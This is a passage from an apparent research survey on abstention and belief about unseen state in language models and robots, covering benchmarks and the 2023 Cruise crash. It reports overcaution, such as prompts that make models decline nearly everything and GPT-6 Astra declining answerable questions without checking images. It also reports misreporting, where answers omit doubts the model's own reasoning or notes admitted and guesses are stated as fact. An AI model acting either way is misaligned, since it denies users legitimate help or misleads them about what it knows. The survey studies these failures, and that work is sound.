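| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 9.5% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in AbstainEQA, the overall figures cover other problems besides unseen state. Only about a fifth of the instructions name an object that is not in the picture. Many of the others are ambiguous, contradict themselves or ask for something already done, such as turning off a monitor that is off.

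The standard prompt told the model to say what it would do to complete the task and did not mention declining. Yeke and colleagues then tried a prompt that allowed the model to decline, listed reasons for declining and gave examples. In a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 18.2% with the standard prompt and 93.6% with the new one. GPT-5.4 Mini declined 15.4% and 88.6%, respectively.

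It is unclear how much of this rise is an improvement, because all 6,069 instructions in RoboAbstention call for abstention, and a robot that refused every task would score 100%. The new prompt included one example of a task to carry out, picking up a blue sponge, but the test did not check whether the robot would still do such tasks. A prompt can raise recall by making a system decline everything, as happened with the exploring robot in AbstainEQA, whose recall reached almost 100%.

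*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing software agents on pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail that makes one of them unsafe or impossible to complete properly. The agent gets credit only if it declines that task and completes the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, with 59.5%.

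### When searching is the right response

Yeke and colleagues used a language model to sort the cases in which GPT-5.4 failed to decline. In the largest group, with 964 replies, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible targets. Such a guess can be sensible if the person wants any of the wooden blocks and can easily correct a mistake.

The fourth-largest group, "Search and Act", contains 287 replies. In one, the robot says that it will scan the desk for a missing note and pick it up once found. Yeke and colleagues count this as a failure because the robot proceeds as if it can find the note. But a note missing from one photograph may be behind the monitor, and scanning the desk is an information-gathering action that would show whether it is there. The mistake would be to search forever or to pick up a different piece of paper.

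The scoring of such replies is also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 Mini judged whether each reply was an abstention, under instructions to count "I would first scan the area to locate it" as one. A robot that planned to scan the desk could therefore pass or fail depending on whether it also said what it would do after finding the note.

RoboAbstention makes searching look less useful than it would be in a home. Yeke and colleagues had Claude choose missing objects that would be implausible in the scene, so a search would rarely find them. In a home, people usually ask for things they believe are there, so the request itself is evidence that the object is nearby.

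Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, cite an experiment in which people misremembered where an object was about one time in seven. Suppose a person tells the robot that a plate is in the kitchen, and is right six times in seven. The robot has checked 80% of the places in the kitchen where the plate could be and would have recognised it. The probability that the plate is in the part it has not checked is

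(6/7 × 0.2) / (6/7 × 0.2 + 1/7) ≈ 0.55

The robot should probably keep looking. Once it has checked 95% of the places, the probability falls to 0.23, and asking the person may be better than checking the rest.

In the VLN-NF test, a robot has to go to a named room and search it, then either identify the requested object or report that it is not there. Each instruction that names a present object has a counterpart that names an absent one. A correct decision earns credit in proportion to the share of the room's objects the robot has seen. The robot loses credit if its search was much shorter or longer than a reference search. For example, a robot that correctly reports "not found" after seeing 60% of the objects and covering half the reference distance scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

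The best system in the test, which used the older GPT-3.5, scored 6.1 out of 100. It reached the right room and made the right decision in 37.6% of cases, which means that long searches caused much of the shortfall. With GPT-4o, that success rate rose to 41.4%, but the system searched more than twice as far and its score fell to 5.6. When the GPT-3.5 version wrongly reported an object missing, it had usually failed to reach the right room.

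Liu and colleagues' software tests offer a simpler way to score a search, by separating tools that only read information from tools that change something. For tasks that involve a change, the agent may look things up before declining, but it fails if it makes the change first. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that they could not book a replacement. By the same rule, a robot could scan the desk for the note without penalty, and would fail only if it disturbed something before it had enough evidence.

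AbstainEQA also shows searches that were probably useless. An exploring agent using GPT-4o processed an average of 51 frames for unanswerable questions and 36 for answerable ones. Wu and colleagues also analysed 100 successful trips, including 14 in which the question required a physical action. In 10 of those 14, the agent travelled further than it did for the answerable version of the question. The agent could not open a box, so walking further could not reveal the contents.

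Agents often fail even when they can use their surroundings to find things out. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) has 35 tasks that require an agent to learn something by acting. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 41.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 35.7%.

### More reasoning and larger models

Reasoning before answering often made models less likely to decline. In AbstainEQA, Qwen3-VL-32B's recall, the share of questions it should have declined that it did decline, fell from 31.3% to 21.7% when it reasoned first. Recall for the smallest version, with two billion parameters, rose slightly from 23.6% to 25.6%.

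In RoboAbstention, Yeke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Mini at four levels of reasoning.

| Reasoning level | All instructions declined | Object not in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Low | 14.8% | 9.4% |
| Medium | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| High | 9.8% | 4.6% |

They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to devise workarounds. Some of these may have been plans to search, so part of the fall for missing objects could be due to the scoring.

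Pramono and colleagues, who also measured how often models wrongly declined answerable questions, found that the effect of reasoning varied by model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49% of the unanswerable cases with reasoning and 34% without it, and rarely declined an answerable one either way. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL declined 29% of the unanswerable cases, while the ordinary version declined 38%. In about a quarter of a sample of the reasoning version's unsupported answers, the reasoning contained doubts that the final answer left out.

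Model size made no consistent difference either. In AbstainEQA, Qwen3-VL's recall rose from 23.6% with two billion parameters to 33.9% with eight billion, then fell to 31.3% with 32 billion. In RoboAbstention, the three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, declined 12.5%, 14.2% and 12.9% of the instructions.

### Newer models and marked guesses

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published AbstainEQA or RoboAbstention results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two related tests from November 2026 cover some models of that generation, though neither involves a robot.

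*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks models 1,721 questions about videos of household and other daily activities. Unlike AbstainEQA, it also includes cases where the video does not show the answer but contains clues that narrow it down. In these cases, the model should guess and mark its answer as a guess, for example with "probably".

AbstainEQA would count such a guess as a failure to abstain. A robot that said "The bathroom floor is probably dry, but I haven't seen it" would get no more credit for abstention than one that simply said "dry", even though the first reply is much safer for a person about to walk in.

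The ordinary prompt in Zhang and colleagues' test requested a brief answer. The other prompt offered three options: answer, guess or decline.

| Correct response | GPT-6.1 Terra, ordinary | GPT-6.1 Terra, three options | Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | Gemini 3.8 Flash, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, when the video shows it | 97.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Marked guess, when there are clues | 3.3% | 49.8% | 2.1% | 24.3% |
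| Decline, when there are no clues | 47.9% | 78.0% | 39.4% | 86.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, the two models got the content right on more than 80% of the questions that had only clues, but they almost always stated it as a fact instead of marking it as an assumption. The second prompt made the models decline far more often when they should, and they wrongly declined at most 0.5% of the questions that the video answered. But they also declined many questions on which a guess would have helped, 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 35% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

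In another condition, Zhang and colleagues kept the question but replaced the video with an unrelated one. This is like asking a robot about the bathroom when it has seen only other rooms. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 59% of these questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 67%. With the three options, both declined more than 95%. An unrelated video is easier to notice than a gap in a video of the right place, so models may decline less often when a robot is touring a single home.

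Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the older Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways. They first trained it the usual way, to decline whenever the video did not show the answer. It then declined 92% of the questions where the video gave clues to the answer without showing it, and the share of answerable questions it wrongly declined rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. For the second version, they changed only the 147 training examples with clues, replacing each refusal with a marked guess and the reason for it. This version gave a correct marked guess on 40.4% of the questions with clues, up from 1.6% before training, and wrongly declined 2.1% of the answerable ones.

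This version still responded to the images, unlike the fine-tuned model in AbstainEQA. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the video with a blank one, it declined 95% of the questions it could normally answer. The original model already declined 99.5% of them with the same prompt, so the training preserved this ability but did not create it.

*EarthRecord* (2026) shows newer models declining too soon. It tests agents that use software tools to answer questions about satellite images. GPT-6 Astra correctly replied "insufficient evidence" in all 36 runs that called for it, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 35. But on answerable questions that required recognising something in the images, GPT-6 Astra gave the same reply in 38.8% of runs, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

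GPT-6 Astra usually gave up after two tool calls without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time, so the evidence was available for at least those 12. Opening an image also takes far less effort than sending a robot to another room.

### Robot arms that move anyway

All the models in the tests above can decline by writing a sentence. Vision-language-action models, such as VIM, produce movements and often cannot write a sentence, so the simplest way for them to decline is to keep still.

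Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six of these models an empty instruction in simulation. The robot started moving in every episode, and with five of the models it often completed a task nobody had requested. Fine-tuning one model to hold still when it had no task stopped it from completing unrequested tasks but did not reliably stop it from moving. The fine-tuned model also started to move when the instruction was impossible.

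A robot that fails to complete an impossible task has not necessarily declined it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compared eight models on valid tasks and on altered versions, some of which named an object that was not in the scene. The alterations lowered the rate at which the robots reached the original goal by at least 17 percentage points. But in many of the failed attempts, the robot still moved towards the original target much as it had in the valid task, and failed later.

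Hou and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to check the instruction against the scene and hold back if the two conflicted. The prompt did not consistently stop the robots from pursuing the original task, and some models did worse on valid tasks with it.

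## Tests of whether models know which places they have not seen

The tests in the previous section scored what a model answered or did, so when a model answered without evidence, the score usually did not show whether it had overlooked the gap or had noticed it and answered anyway. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. While a model explores a simulated building, it is prompted to write out its map and pick out the places it has not seen.

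### Exploring three rooms

Each of the 100 buildings in the test has three connected rooms, with four objects in each room. The model is given the number of rooms and the names of the 12 objects, but not where the objects are. It can turn, go to an object it can see, or observe the 90-degree view in front of it. It has up to 20 steps and can stop earlier if it judges that it has seen enough.

Every building comes in two versions with the same layout. One gives the model images. The other gives it short descriptions, such as "front-left and near" for a chair, so it doesn't have to recognise anything. After exploring, the model answers questions about the layout, such as what it would see from a certain object's position.

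At each step of the exploration, Zhang and colleagues also prompt the model to do two things:

1. It writes a map with the coordinates and facing direction of every object it has seen so far.
2. It receives a floor plan with the objects removed and several points marked, and picks the points it has not yet observed.

The second task would be trivial for a robot with an occupancy grid, but a language model has to work out the answer from its earlier observations.

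### The information-gain score

Zhang and colleagues also measure how much a model's observations reveal about where the objects are. Let N be the number of objects, M the number of positions each could have at the start, and Cᵢ the number of positions still possible for object i. The score is

E = 1 − (Σ log₂ Cᵢ) / (N · log₂ M)

It is 0 if the model has learned nothing and 1 if its observations fix the position of every object.

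Suppose there are three objects with 64 possible positions each. Locating each object takes 6 bits, because 64 is 2⁶, so the total uncertainty is 18 bits. After exploring, the model has narrowed the first object to 1 position and the second to 8, but the third could still be in any of its 64. The remaining uncertainty is 0 + 3 + 6 = 9 bits, so the score is 1 − 9/18 = 0.5.

In the real test, each object starts with 400 possible positions on a 20-by-20 grid. Narrowing these down to 20 earns half the credit for that object, since 20 × 20 is 400.

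A separate program rules out positions that conflict with the observations, so the score measures how well the model chose where to look. A model could score 1 and still draw a completely wrong map. The score also treats all remaining positions as equally likely, so a good guess about where things usually are does not raise it. Zhang and colleagues use it mainly for the text version, where each description fits several positions. For images, they measure how much of the building the model has covered.

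### Picking out the unseen places

The F1 score for the marked points combines recall with precision. If five points are unobserved and the model picks four, three of them correctly, its recall is 60% (three of five), its precision is 75% (three of four) and its F1 score is 67%.

Two models from late 2025 did worse with images than with text. GPT-5.2 scored 53.7% with images and 64.5% with text, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.2% and 79.2%. Even with text, both models made many mistakes about where they had already looked.

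These scores are difficult to judge without knowing what share of the points was unobserved. If half were unobserved, a program that picked every point would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 score of 67%, which is better than GPT-5.2 in either version. If 30% were unobserved, the same program would have an F1 score of 46%.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model has a usable belief about what is in the unseen places. The robot in the bathroom example could correctly mark the bathroom as unseen and still be 99.9% sure that the floor was dry. To decide whether to go and look, it needs a reasonable estimate of the probability that the floor is wet, and *Theory of Space* does not test whether it has one. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that earlier studies found large language models fairly well calibrated on separate factual questions, but that staying calibrated about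 hidden surroundings over many steps is a different problem.

The test also covers only unseen objects that stand in the open, where a model can see them by turning or by entering the next room. None is in a closed cupboard, as the bowl was in the earlier example.

### Choosing what to observe

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models observations collected by a scripted program, to find out how much the models' scores drop when they explore on their own. The table shows the average scores on the layout questions.

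| Version | Model | Scripted observations | Own exploration | Steps in own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 46.0% | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 57.3% | 13.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1% | 29.6% | 19.6 |
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 81.5% | 13.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6% | 65.9% | 18.7 |

All three models did worse when they chose their own observations. With images, they took about 14 steps or more, while the scripted explorer needed about nine. The script turns a full circle, goes through a door into the next room, and repeats this until it has covered every room.

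GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, often leaving the current room half explored. It gathered information quickly at first, then made little progress. In the text version it often stopped too early, after 11.4 steps on average, with some positions still unresolved. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked around a room before leaving it, much like the script.

The text scores in the table come from a more thorough script, which explores until it has located every object. Some of GPT-5.2's 18-point drop could therefore be due to the script gathering more information. But Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 text observations from the simple nine-step script, and it scored 83.9%. That is 12 points higher than after its own, slightly longer exploration, so the main problem was where it looked.

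Zhang and colleagues report that the disadvantage of exploring alone grows with the number of rooms. Their results support this for GPT-5.2, which lost 8 points with images in two rooms and 12 in four. Gemini 3 Pro's loss grew from less than 1 point to 5 with images, but shrank from 6 points to 3.5 with text.

People scored 96.4% after 9.8 steps with images, and 86.7% after 10.8 steps with text. The comparison involved only three people and five buildings in each version. Some people found the image version quite easy, but three people are too few for a precise average.

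### Forgetting and failing to update

A model can also observe something correctly and later lose that information. The table shows how accurately the two best models placed objects on their written maps.

| | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position when first seen | 72.4% | 68.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Checks in which a position had not got worse | 56.4% | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
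| Position on the final map | 42.0% | 62.5% | 75.1% | 75.5% |

The problem is clearest in the middle row. Once an object is on the map, Zhang and colleagues check at every later step whether its recorded position has become less accurate since the previous step. With images, this happened in about four out of ten checks. The models were replacing correct entries with wrong ones while they explored other parts of the building.

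The drop from the first row to the last overstates how much the models forgot. The final score covers all 12 objects, so a model loses credit for objects it never found as well as for those it misplaced. GPT-5.2 explored less thoroughly, which may explain part of its larger drop.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the model had finished exploring. The model kept the record of its first exploration and had to explore again to find out what had changed.

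| | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects identified (F1) | 68.0% | 82.5% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Turned objects identified (F1) | 14.3% | 23.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Old facing direction kept on the map | 68.9% | 51.1% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Steps after seeing the last changed object | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the tendency to keep an outdated belief "belief inertia". For a turned object, they check whether the new map shows the same facing direction as the old one. For a moved object, they calculate

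inertia = cos θ · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is how far the model has shifted the object on its map, σ is the model's typical error for objects that did not move, and θ is the angle between the remaining error and the direction back to the old position.

Suppose an object moves four cells east, the old map had it in the right place, and σ is one cell. If the model leaves the object where it was, the inertia is 1. If the model moves it one cell east, the error still points toward the old position, and the inertia is 0.61. If the model places it one cell north of the new position, the error no longer points toward the old position, and the inertia is 0. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.35 with images and 0.13 with text, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.14 with images and 0.06 with text.

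Old positions therefore did hinder the models, especially GPT-5.2. The results for turned objects are harder to interpret. When GPT-5.2 first saw an object in an image, it got the facing direction right only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing among four directions. If a model cannot tell which way a chair faces, a second look gives it little reason to change its map. In the text version, where the descriptions state the direction, GPT-5.2 almost always updated its map.

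Newer models have also shown belief inertia, in a test with software tools instead of rooms. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a set of tools with meaningless names. The agents had to discover by trial what each tool did, and between tasks some of the names switched to different tools. If the name that used to read files now lists folders, an agent can recover efficiently by next trying the name that used to list folders, and continuing this way until it finds the file reader. The agents instead kept retrying names that no longer worked, or tried one tool after another.

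Trying everything was often good enough. When only the names changed, Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 18. When the test also included random failures and time limits, Claude Sonnet 5 completed none and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed four. A robot that responded to a moved object by searching the whole house again would waste far more time than a program that tries 28 tools.

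### Does the written map show what the model uses?

All these findings about maps assume that what a model writes down reflects what it uses to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways.

First, the models received the true map, and their accuracy on the layout questions rose to about 95%. The map format therefore holds enough information to answer almost all of these questions.

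Zhang and colleagues then had the models write out their own maps before answering. The answers became slightly worse, though writing the map should have made little difference if the models already relied on something like it. The researchers conclude that the models have richer information than they put on the map. The drop could also come from new mistakes that the models make when writing the map and then rely on.

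Finally, Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the maps with the scores on the questions. With text, the correlation was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro; with images, it was 0.57 and 0.65. Squared, these figures mean that map accuracy accounts for between 18% and 42% of the variation in scores. Some of that link may come from the buildings, since a confusing layout would make both the map and the answers worse. They treat the map as a useful sign of where a model goes wrong, but not as proof of what causes its answers.

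A stricter check would compare what a model states with what it chooses. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops such tests, which put the same question to a language model many times in fresh conversations. Suppose a robot says there is a 70% chance that the mug is in cupboard A. It may reasonably look first when a mistake would break a stack of glasses and guess when a mistake would only waste a few seconds, but its choices in both situations should fit the same 70%. If they don't, the stated figure is not the belief that guides its actions. If a model passes, the tests have found no contradiction between its statements and its choices, but they haven't proved that it holds the belief.

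### Information that does not reach the action

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, November 2026) looked inside three language models for this gap. The models had to cross a 5-by-5 grid to reach a goal within 24 steps. At each step they could see only the four neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed every free cell and obstacle seen so far and stated that all other cells were unknown.

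Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 13% of the maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 55% and Qwen2.5-32B on 58%. The models often moved back and forth between the same cells, even after observing that the way was blocked.

Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations from before the models chose a move. One classifier labelled each of the 25 cells as free, blocked or unknown. It got the whole map right in 72–80% of cases, while a program that always chose the most common label for each cell never did.

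Another readout estimated how good each possible move was, measured by the distance that would remain to the goal. Suppose the goal is three cells above the agent and the cell directly above the agent is blocked. A step to the left or right leaves four moves to the goal, and a step back leaves six. The table shows how often the readout and the model found the best move.

| Model | Both right | Only the readout right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
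|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The models' activations therefore often contained the information needed for a better move than the one they made. This does not prove that the models could have used it, since a classifier can pick up patterns that play no part in a decision. To test this, Luo and colleagues learned how the activations change when the values of the moves change, and applied similar changes while the models were choosing. On 100 test maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Changing the activations along the direction the readout had used to estimate each move's value affected the models' preferences much less consistently.

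These results are evidence that a model can encode a fact without acting on it, but they are weaker evidence about how models handle uncertainty. The prompt already contained the map, so the models did not have to remember what they had seen. The readout also measured distance as if every unknown cell were free, so it did not include the value of looking before choosing a route. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, so it is unclear whether larger and newer models have the same gap.

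### Newer models in photographed rooms

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, tests newer models on photographs from 72 real indoor scenes. A model starts at one viewpoint with several questions, such as how far the cabinet is from the shelf, and moves between viewpoints for up to 40 steps. It can see only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones. For 63 of the 962 questions in the main results, Liu and colleagues removed every view of an object the model needed to see, so the right reply was "cannot determine".

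The test compares each model's own exploration with a random walk of 40 steps and with the shortest route that shows all the evidence. In the first column, the random walk is limited to the number of photographs the model had in its own exploration.

| Model | Random walk, recent photographs | Random walk, all photographs | Own exploration | Best route | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
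| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.7% | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43.2% | 61.8% | 68.7% | 89.7% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.8% | 59.2% | 61.2% | 80.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.8% | 61.4% | 55.1% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43.2% | 55.6% | 45.2% | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 67.5% | 44.4% |

With equal memory, the four strongest models beat the random walk by 12 to 26 points, so their moves were clearly not random. But all six models still scored 12 to 32 points lower when they chose their own route than with the best route. The Claude models typically stopped after 11 to 17 of their 40 steps. The GPT models mostly used all their steps, but about a third of Sol's and Terra's moves returned to viewpoints they had already visited.

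Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score for its own exploration but declined none of the unanswerable questions. The reply format offered "cannot determine", and the prompt told the model to use it when it lacked the necessary information. In 37.4% of its runs, the model wrote in its notes that it had never seen a particular object, then answered anyway. One note reads "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses".

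Liu and colleagues point out that their scoring favors guessing because it gives no credit for declining a question that has an answer. Without any photographs, Opus scored 44% on answerable questions. When it has not seen an object, guessing therefore has a higher expected score than declining unless the chance that the question is unanswerable is above about 31%. Across the whole test, under 7% of questions were unanswerable. However, the prompt did not explain the scoring, so the model may simply tend to give an answer. That habit would be much less useful in a home, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

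GPT-6.1 Terra came closest to declining to answer only when it lacked the evidence, but it also declined 39% of the questions that had answers. Many of those questions were about objects it had seen earlier, in photographs it could no longer access. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking Terra and Haiku, at the end of each run, whether they knew where each object was.

| Objects given a position on request | GPT-6.1 Terra | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
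|---|---|---|
| Seen, photograph still available | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Seen, photograph no longer available | 14.6% | 47.2% |
| Never seen | 18.3% | 29.7% |

Haiku gave positions for almost a third of the objects it had never seen. Only 32% of those positions were in the right quarter of the area around the starting point, where random guessing would get 25%. Haiku did not mark these positions as assumptions, although it could have replied that it did not know.

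Terra made fewer such guesses, but treated objects it had forgotten much like objects it had never seen. This is sensible when the robot is deciding whether to decline a question, but works poorly when it is deciding where to explore, because it may go back to places it has already searched. The test sets the limit of eight recent photographs, and a real robot could store more.

### Keeping the belief outside the model

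A robot can also keep its belief in a separate program, as CoCo-TAMP does for the objects in a home. *Belief-State Engine* proposes this for language-model agents in general. The program updates the probabilities with the POMDP formula, and the language model uses them to choose an action. People can inspect the stored belief, unlike whatever a language model keeps in its activations.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent benefits from having a probability for each place or only needs a list of the places it has not ruled out. When every place was equally likely, the list contained most of the useful information. When some places were much more likely than others, an agent that received the probabilities searched more efficiently than one that received the same places in random order.

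A robot that knows which places it has not seen can search faster if it also knows how likely each one is to contain the object. Suppose a bowl is in one of four cupboards, with probabilities of 0.54, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.09. A robot that knows only that all four are possible opens 2.5 cupboards on average to find the bowl. A robot that opens them in order from most to least likely opens about 1.8.

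## Two robotaxi failures: moving on a wrong assumption and stopping for confirmation

Driverless taxis in San Francisco have done harm both by acting on a wrong assumption and by waiting for confirmation. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a woman, misjudged where she was and dragged her along the road as it pulled over. In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at traffic lights that had lost power and waited for staff to confirm that they could go.

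The Cruise car's mistake came from its object tracking, its map and a fixed rule for collisions. Waymo attributes its delays to a surge of requests to its staff. Neither failure, then, is evidence about language models.

### The Cruise crash, second by second

A filing by Cruise (2024) to a California regulator includes an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. Exponent studied the car's recordings and interviewed Cruise's engineers, but the public version leaves out many technical details.

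At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without passengers was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars started across Market Street, and a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against the pedestrian signal. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
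|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
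| 0 | It hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit her too. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken at least another 1.1 seconds.

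A computer can react faster than a person. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. It began braking about half a second later. Following the rule of stopping within the space already seen would not have helped, because she landed in space the car had correctly seen was free.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car also failed to respond to earlier warning signs. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planner did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her.

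### The rule that made the car pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software had stopped reliably recognising the woman as a person, but this did not affect its response because it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

The car's response depended on where the software thought the impact was. If the software had classed the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Because it thought it had detected a side collision, the response was an "outermost lane stop", which moves the car to the edge of the road. This was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that the car falls back on when something goes wrong. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the risk in such a stop does not have to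 be the lowest possible.

To locate an impact, the software used the object's tracked position just before it. At that moment, the car's lidars, the laser sensors it used for tracking, could detect only one of the woman's legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane. The track wrongly put her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

A map error contributed to the second movement. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car set off again after about a twentieth of a second.

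When the car stopped the second time, it still had not recognised that anybody was underneath. The woman's body resisted the movement, and one of the rear wheels turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this as a loss of driving ability and ended the manoeuvre. Koopman notes that if it had not, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later the company stopped operating its driverless cars elsewhere too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software, all faulty. According to the report, the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain how the new version decides between staying in place and pulling over.

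Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars were driving more than four million miles a week by February 2026. In a fleet that drove this much, the same fault would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

### What the car could not see and what it misread

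The crash was partly a wrong guess about unseen state, because the lidars could not detect most of the woman's body just before the impact. But by the time the car started to pull over, it had already collected a good deal of evidence that she was there:

- It had tracked her for more than half a minute.
- Its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her in the next lane.
- It had detected something directly in front of it and braked.
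- Its anti-lock brakes had reacted when the front wheel ran over her.
- Her feet and lower legs were visible in the images from its left side camera.

The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car but did not identify or track them. The car therefore failed mainly because it misread data it already had. Checking again with the same software might not have helped, but a person looking at the images could probably have recognised what had happened. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from a later interview, one of them could "see and hear" the bumps.

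Koopman compares the car's behaviour to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby. Losing track of somebody is weak evidence that they have gone, especially if they are in a place the sensors cover poorly. Suppose the car starts with a 95% belief that the woman is right next to it, and its sensors miss a person lying against the bumper 80% of the time. If the sensors then detect nobody, the probability that she is there becomes

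(0.95 × 0.8) / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

A car that kept such a belief would still have been almost certain that she was there. The software instead classified the collision as a side impact and responded on that basis. Exponent does not mention any allowance for the chance that the collision was frontal.

### Why the car should have stayed still

Staying still was the better choice whether the car had hit the woman with its front or its side. If she was under the car, any movement could injure her further. After a side collision, she could still have been lying next to a wheel. The car also had almost nothing to gain by moving, since it was already in the outermost lane.

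A car in a middle lane would have more reason to pull over. Suppose blocking the lane until help arrives is a loss of 1, and driving off with a person underneath is a loss of 1,000. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. It can hardly be that sure two seconds after hitting something that may have been a pedestrian.

Staying can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, next to a fire or just past a blind bend on a fast road. If the loss from staying is 500 instead of 1, the car should move unless the probability is above one half. None of these dangers was present on a city street with a 25-mph limit.

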